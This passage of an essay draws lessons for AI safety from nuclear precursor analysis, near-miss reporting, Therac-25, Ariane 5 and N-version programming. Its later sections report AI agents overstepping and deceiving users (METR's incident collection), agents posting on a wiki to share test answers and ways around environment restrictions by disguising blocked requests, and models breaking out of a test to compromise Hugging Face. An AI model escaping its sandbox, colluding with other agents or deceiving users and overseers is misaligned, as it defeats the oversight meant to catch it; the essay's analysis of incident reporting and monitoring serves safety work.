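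As the Lewis committee had recommended in 1978, the NRC began to apply Rasmussen's method to events that had done no damage. Operators must report certain faults and incidents. Analysts screen out about 85% of these reports, then calculate how likely each remaining event was to lead to core damage. In the two-pump example, suppose the leak happens while one pump is out for repair. The other fails once in 100 demands, so the chance of losing the core's cooling is 1 in 100. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Such a figure might have helped the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, whose colleague could point to a harmless outcome.

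Davis-Besse later showed the limits of the system. In 2001 inspectors at other plants found serious cracks in the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002 because the owner wanted a delay and the evidence of immediate danger seemed incomplete. In March workers found that acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a football through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding in the water. Engineers had known for years that the acid attacked this steel, and the NRC had the power to stop the plant.

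### Causes that someone had foreseen

The worst nuclear accidents also had causes that people had noticed beforehand. The shutdown rods at Chernobyl had graphite ends, which could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. Engineers measured this effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania. The designers told other plants but did not change the rods in time. On 26 April 1986 the crew at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button with nearly all the rods withdrawn, and the reactor exploded.

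In 2008 staff at Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were designed for less than 6 metres. Managers asked for more research. On 11 March 2011 a wave about 14 metres high flooded the site and disabled all but one of its emergency diesel generators. Most of the generators were in basements, and adding more there would have helped as little as the third pump in the example. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

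| Cause of failure | How people first learned of it | What happened before they dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency water misses the core | Experiment | No accident |
| Vessel steel becomes brittle | Experiment and steel samples | No accident |
| Graphite-tipped rods raise the power | Experiment | Chernobyl |
| Fire disables all emergency cooling | Analysis and small fires | Browns Ferry |
| Rising gauge misleads operators | Precursor | Three Mile Island |
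| Acid eats the vessel lid | Precursors at other plants | A hole, found in time |
| Tsunami floods the generators | Calculation | Fukushima |
| Small leak produces hydrogen within hours | Accident | Three Mile Island |

Only the speed of the hydrogen surprised nearly everyone. But hindsight makes this record of foresight look better than it was. After an accident, investigators can search for the memo that predicted it, but beforehand that memo was mixed in with many others about dangers that never led to accidents. Foresight prevented accidents most reliably when people could measure the danger and a regulator made them act on the result.

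### What foresight needed, and whether AI offers it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Those on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic. One recommends "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance. Another suggests that developers decide beforehand which incidents they will report.

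Nuclear engineers could meet such demands partly because they knew the physics. That knowledge allowed Rasmussen's team to cut 130,000 accident sequences to a manageable number. The team warned that this worked because a reactor's systems are tightly coupled, and might not work for other technologies. Perrow saw tight coupling as a source of accidents, but here it also made them easier to analyse. There is no comparably short list of what an AI agent with a command line can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as still nascent compared with nuclear practice, although several methods are emerging. Developers can already draw a fault tree for the permissions, approvals and monitors around a model, but they have much more trouble with the branch where the model itself misbehaves.

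It also helped that reactor designs changed slowly. Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves that many industries used. In the two cases where they could compare their predictions for whole systems with experience, the figures agreed to within about a factor of two. They refused to extend their estimate to the reactors of the year 2000, because those might be different. Hatz lists the speed of AI progress among the main differences between the two fields, and some of the works reviewed recommend safety rules that allow for abilities that emerge unexpectedly. A failure rate measured on one AI model may be out of date by the time a regulator has checked it.

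Nuclear regulators could also refuse a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building up to a similar power over AI. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval. The works that Hatz reviews point out some obstacles. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, and there is less agreement about the risks of AI than there was about the bomb after Hiroshima.

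A legislature could create a licensing power without waiting for a science of AI models. A regulator that could not calculate the risk might then assume a very bad accident and require a barrier that would contain it, as the AEC did before 1966. But the AEC lost confidence in its barrier when reactors became more powerful, and an AI regulator would have to recheck its own barrier with each more capable model.

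## Near misses: do small failures reveal the causes of large ones?

In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant without causing serious harm. Eighteen months later, the same fault helped destroy a reactor at Three Mile Island. Near misses seldom resemble a later disaster so closely. Most failures of today's AI agents hurt nobody. They already give developers plenty to study if they have the same causes as the failures people fear, but otherwise a developer could fix all of them and learn little about the more serious ones.

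### Heinrich's triangle

H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known case for studying small accidents. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 minor injuries and 1 a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at 1 serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damaged property and 600 near misses. Welly's *What is the safety triangle* attributes a version with 3,000 near misses for each death to the oil company ConocoPhillips.

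People use the triangle to support two claims. The first is that a workplace with many small accidents is more likely to have a terrible one. The second is that small and terrible accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones also prevents the terrible ones. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, for example because large workplaces have more accidents of every kind.

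Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his data are lost. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of the book and found that Heinrich kept changing his description of the 330 accidents. In the first edition, in 1931, he wrote that they all had the same cause. In the second he called them similar instead, and in the third he added that they had happened to the same person. In 1959, he wrote that he had studied more than 5,000 cases. By his own ratio, nobody would have been hurt in over 4,500 of them, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

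Many safety managers also misread the major injury category at the top of the triangle. Heinrich counted an injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation office, which in practice meant almost anything that needed more than first aid. We can therefore infer very little about deaths from his ratio. The ratio also doesn't vary with the hazard. Manuele imagines a builder who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor and who, on Heinrich's figures, would have a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

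The usual counterexample is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tall distillation column. Flammable liquid spilled out of a vent stack and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's low rate of personal injuries had misled managers about the risk of an explosion, since injuries such as cut hands don't indicate whether a column is being overfilled.

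But Texas City had also had more useful near misses. Federal investigators found eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack in earlier years, and found that the liquid had risen too high during most start-ups. The case is good evidence against judging the risk of disaster from minor injuries. It also suggests that people can learn a lot from near misses that involve the same dangerous process.

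### Testing the triangle

The largest test of the claim about counts is *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018). It used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to check whether accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a given year. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

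| Event | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Yorio and Moore concluded that the triangle exists, although its shape depended on how they sorted the injuries. But most of the effect disappeared once they controlled for the size of the mine and the other kinds of event. Ordinary injuries then predicted almost nothing. Events that hurt nobody still predicted a little, and ten more of them would raise the odds of a death by about 22%. These were serious events such as fires, explosions, roof falls and hoist failures, which mines have to report even when everyone escapes.

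Airline data seem to contradict the triangle. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared large American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. Airlines with more nonfatal incidents tended to have a slightly lower risk of killing a passenger (correlation −0.10). The correlation was −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents.

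This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barnett and Wang also found that chance could explain the differences in death rates among the seven largest established airlines over a similar period. If those differences were mostly luck, no measure of small accidents could have predicted them. They still thought safety staff should learn what they could from every incident, and objected only to using the number of incidents to measure an airline's safety.

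Construction companies, which usually judge safety by the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, have the same problem with small numbers. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) found that 96% to 98% of the variation in this rate at ten companies was random. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours could have a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. The rate was not associated with deaths, and the researchers inferred that deaths happen for different reasons. They may well be right, but a measure this noisy would probably show no association even if the reasons were the same.

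Changes over time are stronger evidence. Manuele cites American insurance data in which, between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. Employers evidently made more progress in preventing small injuries than expensive ones.

Manuele makes an exception for frequent accidents that involve a lot of energy, such as contact with electricity or moving vehicles. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, a more recent study of 31 utility and construction organisations by Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, supports this. Trained assessors looked for hazards with more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly what an 80 kg worker gains by falling 1.9 metres, and recorded how many had a safeguard, such as a solid barrier, that would work even if somebody made a mistake. Organisations with more such safeguards had fewer serious injuries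 and deaths over long periods. Companies with lower ordinary injury rates in the past also tended to control these hazards better, so those rates were still of some use.

The evidence therefore favours choosing which near misses to study by how badly they could have ended. American nuclear regulators do this when they calculate how close an event came to damaging a reactor's core. AI investigators could likewise start with an agent that had permission to delete a customer's data and nearly deleted it, rather than with the thousands of wrong answers.

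### Aviation's confidential reports

A near miss can prevent an accident only if the right people hear about it. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what it meant to be "cleared" for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

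NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and hazards. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes their names before adding a report to the public database. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The system has received about two million reports.

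In November 2018, shortly after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, a captain complained to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that pilots were flying the aircraft without adequate training or documentation on its new systems. The hazard was real, but NASA can only pass on such warnings and has no authority to ground aircraft. The second crash came four months later.

Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often things go wrong, because a rise may only mean that more people have started reporting. Barnett and Wang note that reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on large American airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. More reporting could be one reason the two moved in opposite directions.

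### Who records AI's near misses

No comparable system is in wide use for AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The nearest public equivalent is the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports of harm and near harm. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a copy with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The reports come from sources such as news articles, research papers and official investigations. Journalists will write about a warehouse robot that punctures a can of bear repellent and puts 24 workers in hospital, but they are much less likely to hear about a near miss, such as a robot denting the can without puncturing it.

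In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies shared the other 2 anonymously. METR grades each case by how far the agent overstepped and how well it hid what it had done. The grades depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. As in the nuclear regulators' approach, an incident can get a high grade without having done any damage.

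In 25 of the cases the agent both overstepped and deceived. In 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase its records, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this collection, because METR found more than 100 successful cheats in its tests and included only the ones it thought most interesting. It also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

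One such gap became public in September 2026. From late May until 22 June, OpenAI's agents had posted on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they made roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. They shared answers to timed research tasks and ways around the restrictions on their test environment. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts. Outside researchers later reconstructed and published them using the wiki's edit history.

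OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment already described in its research publications. By contrast, when its models broke out of a test in July and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day as a security incident.

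The wiki episode was a near miss. It wasted a moderator's time, but agents that share ways to escape a test environment could do far more damage. The breach at Hugging Face followed within weeks. The timing does not prove that the two had a common cause, but outsiders could not consider the possibility while they knew about only one of them. OpenAI has since promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. By mid-October, according to Fortune, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

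American state laws require companies to report very few near misses. Of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53, only deception by a model that raises the risk of a catastrophe can occur without actual harm. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, though an earlier version had set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to The Paypers, the act takes effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, and a similar Illinois law is due to take effect at the same time. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

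| Source of reports | Does it include near misses? | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Volunteers who submit reports, and editors |
| METR's collection | Yes | METR, largely from what companies publish |
| OpenAI's published cases | Yes | OpenAI |
| California and New York | Only some deception by models | The developer, under a legal duty |
| European Union | No | The company, under a legal duty |

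The wiki episode probably would not have met California's test. Some of the agents' methods disguised blocked requests as legitimate traffic, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's controls. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

A reporting system for AI would also have to protect different people than NASA's does. Often only the crew knows about a pilot's mistake, so the FAA offers the crew immunity. An AI agent's mistake is usually recorded in its transcript, and the company that holds the transcript is the one with a motive to keep quiet. The two anonymous cases in METR's collection suggest that companies will share some incidents if nobody can trace the incidents back to them.

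### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can also use the failures they have seen to estimate how many they haven't. Suppose a developer puts an agent through 2,000 test runs and sorts the failures into modes. Some modes appear many times, and 12 appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next run will show a new failure mode:

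n₁ / N = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%

Here n₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and N the number of runs. To see why this works, set one run aside and ask whether it would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. It would have been if its failure appears nowhere else, which is true of 12 runs in 2,000. More formally, if each run shows mode *i* with probability pᵢ, the average value of n₁/N is

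Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that a mode stays hidden for N − 1 runs and then appears in the next one.

At 0.6%, users would at first meet a new kind of failure about once in every 167 tasks. A developer who keeps testing until the figure looks low enough is more likely to be misled by the result. If a safety limit calculated from the data has a 5% chance of being wrong at any one check, a developer who makes 20 independent checks has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong limit. Successive checks on the same test share most of their data, so the real chance is lower than 64%, but still above 5%.

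Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. Their method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new failure is below some level *u*. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(u − Z)

where Z is 1 if the run shows a new failure mode and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the size of the bet. With *u* at 1% and λ at 0.5, a run with nothing new adds 0.5% to the money, and a new failure takes away almost half. As long as the true chance stays at 1% or more, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler does reach $20, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%. This takes 601 runs in a row with nothing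 new, and each new failure adds about 137 more.

Early runs produce enough new failures to ruin this gambler, so Li and colleagues divide the money among bets of different sizes that start at different times. They tried the method on records of real sessions with coding agents. The chance of a new failure began at about 15%, and they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that it had fallen below 10%. In 97.3% of 1,000 simulated tests, the limit stayed above the true figure throughout.

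An AI judge sorted the failures in these records into 538 modes, from at most 1,033 failed sessions, or fewer than two sessions per mode. Marten, by contrast, sorted 649 boiler explosions into six groups of causes. The number of modes depends on how finely the judge and the researchers divided the failures, and different modes may share a mechanism. But if coding agents fail in so many unrelated ways, fixing one small failure will do little to prevent others.

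The calculation also assumes that the tests have the same mix of tasks as real use. Suppose 6 of the 12 failure modes seen once came from a type of task that made up 1% of the tests but makes up 10% of real use. Each of those 6 should be weighted by ten, and each of the other 6 by slightly less than one, which raises the estimate from 0.6% to about 3.3%. Li and colleagues include a correction of this kind, but the developer has to know how the two mixes differ. No correction can account for a type of task that never appeared in the tests.

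Reweighting the tasks does not help either if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Kasneci and Kasneci also describe agents that store misleading material in one session and treat it as reliable in a later one. A test that starts every run with an empty memory would miss such failures.

The estimate also does not measure how much harm a failure does. It would be 0.6% whether the unseen failures were misspelt comments or deleted databases. Li and colleagues point out that sampling cannot put an upper bound on the expected harm if a failure too rare to appear in any test could do unlimited damage.

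## Software: did accidents lead to a science of failure?

Engineers moved from counting failures in boilers, axles and aircraft to explaining them by finding the physical processes that caused them. Software has no equivalent process of wear, because a program does not rust or crack, and its ten-millionth run follows the same instructions as its first. It is therefore doubtful that engineers can learn anything as general as the law of crack growth from software accidents. This matters for AI because a trained model does not wear out either.

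### Faults that are there from the start

In March 1983 the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) analysed the safety of its Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. AECL wrote that software "does not degrade due to wear, fatigue, or reproduction process". It assumed that testing had removed most programming errors, and it left the rest out of the calculation.

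AECL was right that software does not wear out, but that was no reason to ignore it. A program fails because its designers made a mistake, not because of what happened to it in service, as with an axle. The mistake stays in the code until some input or accident of timing triggers it, so nobody can use the program's age or load to schedule inspections. Every copy contains the same mistake, so a backup copy adds no protection against it.

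### Therac-25

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a metal cone evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target and cone in place, it would hit the patient directly. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL relied mostly on software in the Therac-25.

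Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive radiation overdoses to six patients. Leveson says in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the design and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A few months later a hospital in Yakima, Washington, dismissed the idea that its machine had burned a patient, partly because of that figure.

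On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading far below the dose she had ordered. She saw such messages all the time, so she pressed the key to carry on. The patient, who should have received 180 rads, died five months later. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and found nothing wrong. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

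The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated her keystrokes until the message came back. It appeared only when they typed quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

After an operator finished entering a prescription, the program spent about 8 seconds setting the machine's magnets. It should have kept checking for corrections during that time, but a misplaced instruction made it stop checking early. If the operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within those 8 seconds, this part of the program missed the change, but another part, running at the same time, moved the turntable to match the new mode. The beam was then set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons. Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which of two simultaneous tasks acts first.

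In January 1987 a different mistake gave a patient at Yakima an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran a setup routine hundreds of times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter occupied a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment. Even if every press had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a zero, a tester who pressed the button 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Investigators could not reproduce the accident on the machine, and AECL found the fault by reading the code.

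Hager's work is a good example of learning a failure mechanism from an accident, but that mechanism did not explain the 1987 accident at Yakima. Leveson and Turner conclude that "there is always another software bug". AECL eventually also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, whatever the software was doing. An official at the US regulator wrote that he could not be certain all the faults were gone, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

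The Therac-20 supports that approach, because its software contained the Tyler fault too. At a teaching centre in Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began making unusual corrections at the keyboard. The interlocks kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt, and the centre treated the blown fuses as a nuisance until its physicist heard about Tyler.

### Ariane 5

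On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one line of code that converted a number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one. The number was larger than 32,767, the most that format can hold.

The line belonged to the navigation units, whose software came from Ariane 4. The value had always stayed small on that rocket, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to save computing time, and reasoned that this one had a large margin.

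When the conversion failed, the backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The active unit ran identical code and did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the rocket's nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The designers had chosen to shut down a failing unit with random hardware faults in mind, for which switching to a backup makes sense.

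The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Its designers had kept it running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which had happened once, in 1989. If the units had kept running despite the error, the rocket would probably have survived.

The Board reported within seven weeks of the crash. It had telemetry, the code, and the contents of the units' memory, which were recovered after the crash. When engineers ran the navigation software on the ground with the actual flight path, it failed in the same way. The Comet investigators had needed months, and a water tank, to reproduce their failure. The Board also pointed out that a ground test with Ariane 5's planned path would have exposed the fault before the launch. The partners had agreed to leave that path out of the units' specification.

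### Designing faults out

Software engineers now have names for all three of these faults. Since 2006 the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, has run a public catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which has more than 900 entries. It lists race conditions as CWE-362, counters that run past their limit as CWE-190, and faulty conversions between numeric types as CWE-681. Each entry describes how the weakness arises and how to avoid it, much as a boiler code does for seams.

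Memory errors are the best evidence that this kind of knowledge can prevent failures. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name and someone enters 100. In a language such as C, the extra 36 bytes may overwrite adjacent memory, including the address of the instruction the computer will run next. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take over the machine. Security specialists described this danger in the early 1970s, and in 1988 the Morris worm exploited it to spread across the internet. The mechanism is fully characterised, since anyone can reproduce it and say exactly which inputs will trigger it.

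Programmers went on making the mistake for decades. Languages that prevent it had long existed, but they were often slower. Rust, first released in stable form in 2015, catches most such errors before the program runs and barely slows it down. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the security flaws in Android to 24% in five years, mainly because its programmers had written new code in safer languages. They left most of the old code alone. Unlike metal, code tends to get safer with age if nobody adds to it, because people gradually find and fix its faults.

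To go further, an engineer can write down precisely what a program must never do, then prove step by step that it never does it. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. *CompCert*, a compiler that translates C into machine code, was an early success in 2005, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). But its proofs were eight times as long as the compiler, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports, and few companies could afford to write proofs that long.

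AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove properties of software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely tested open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases patched them before writing the proof. An earlier proof of a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

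The work started from existing tests that feed random inputs to the libraries and wait for a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of sampling could have given the same assurance. The guarantee holds for 239 specified entry points and for a mathematical model of the chip and operating system. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library that returns wrong answers could still pass.

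Ariane 5 shows how much a proof's usefulness depends on its assumptions. If engineers had tried to prove that the conversion could not overflow at any speed, they would have failed and found the fault. But a valid proof that assumed Ariane 4's speeds would not have prevented the loss of the rocket.

### Code that works as designed

Kroll and colleagues distinguish verification, which means checking that a system was built to its specification, from validation, which means checking that it was the right system to build. Proof is a tool for verification. Leveson has long argued that most of the danger comes from the requirements engineers set for software.

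*The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (Leveson, 2004) compares Ariane 5 with four other failures between 1996 and 2000. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because programmers used imperial units instead of metric ones. Mars Polar Lander probably cut its engines about 40 metres above the ground because its touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew the sensors did this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements. A wrong constant left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit. Controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months after mistaken software changes and a failed recovery attempt.

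In most of these cases the pieces of software did what their designers intended. All except Mars Climate Orbiter also involved functions that were unnecessary or were running when nobody needed them. Five accidents are a small sample, though, and in hindsight almost any failure looks like a missing requirement. The fault that destroyed Ariane 5 was both a coding error and an omission from the specification. Programmers may also have become better at catching coding errors, which would leave requirements as the cause of most remaining accidents.

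Leveson (2017) finds in *The Therac-25* that little has changed in the thirty years since the accidents. Engineers still replace hardware interlocks with software and assume that code that was safe in one machine will be safe in another. Boeing made that mistake with the 737 MAX. Radiation machines have also continued to give overdoses, which suggests that documenting an accident well is not enough to prevent others like it.

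Leveson also rejects the failure probabilities that engineers assign to software. AECL's original analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure. She argues that anyone who knew enough about a particular flaw to calculate its probability would know enough to repair it. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can check, not probability forecasts. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and Leveson reports that no submarine built under the programme has been lost. The programme mainly aims to keep water out of the hull, so its record is weaker evidence that the approach would work for software.

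She identifies a real difference between software failures and metal fatigue. An engineer can use Paris's law and a few measurements to estimate how many flights a cracked wing has left. Ariane's engineers could have calculated exactly which speeds would cause an overflow, but they could not have worked out how many more overflows the code contained just from knowing how overflows work.

### Separate programmers, same mistakes

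An obvious way to guard against a hidden mistake in a program is to have several teams write it separately and use the majority result. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps on its A310. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

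Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran every program on the same million cases. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If pᵢ is the failure rate of program *i* and the failures are independent, the expected number of cases on which at least two programs fail is roughly

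1,000,000 × Σ pᵢpⱼ

added up over every pair of programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts this at 127. The actual number was 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For instance, several students forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. They had not copied one another, and every shared fault in the first analysis involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were simply easy to get wrong.

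Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment using AI agents from five systems to write code in three languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026).

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Shared failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Actual shared failures | 1,255 | 429 |

Voting still helped, since single programs failed on 387 of the million cases on average and groups of three on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought their specification was not to blame.

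The results make it less likely that AI can be made safe by having different models check one another. A second model is probably still worth having, but multiplying the two failure rates could understate the chance that both fail, because the models may make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested studying which mistakes programmers share and designing the versions to avoid them. Developers could do the same with AI monitors by measuring which bad actions several monitors miss.

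### Whether trained models can share this knowledge

Software engineers have learned about failure mechanisms from accidents and attacks, but their knowledge is more like a boiler code than a law of crack growth. They can recognise a kind of fault, forbid it, and sometimes prove that a program does not contain it, though they cannot use the mechanism to calculate when the next failure will happen.

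A trained model has some of the properties that made this possible. All its copies share the same weights, and a developer who has kept the right version and settings can rerun a failure many times. It is harder to work out what else would trigger the failure. Once Ariane's investigators had found the faulty line of code, they could describe every input that would trigger the fault, and they recommended checking the rest of the flight software for similar assumptions. OpenAI could collect examples of GPT-4o's flattery, but there was no such line to show which other prompts would produce it.

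Engineers can still catalogue such failures. Since 2024, MITRE's catalogue has had an entry for software that lets untrusted text change a language model's instructions, the weakness behind attacks like EchoLeak. But while a simple length check can stop a name from overflowing its 64 bytes, no equally simple check can tell whether a sentence in an email will change what a model does. Proof is difficult for a similar reason. An engineer can state precisely that a program must not write outside its memory, but not that a model must never mislead its user.

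The software around a model is ordinary code, so the older knowledge applies in full. Developers can build the equivalent of the Therac-20's interlocks. If an agent cannot delete a database without a person's approval, it does not matter why it tried, and engineers may be able to prove that it cannot bypass the permission system. Such interlocks work against dangers that someone can define in advance, such as a strong beam without a target. They offer little protection against harm done through permitted actions, such as bad advice that a user trusts. The barrier also has to be sound. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and proofs like those of Anthropic and Theorem could help developers build a stronger one.

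## Broken metal and misbehaving models: what investigators can recover

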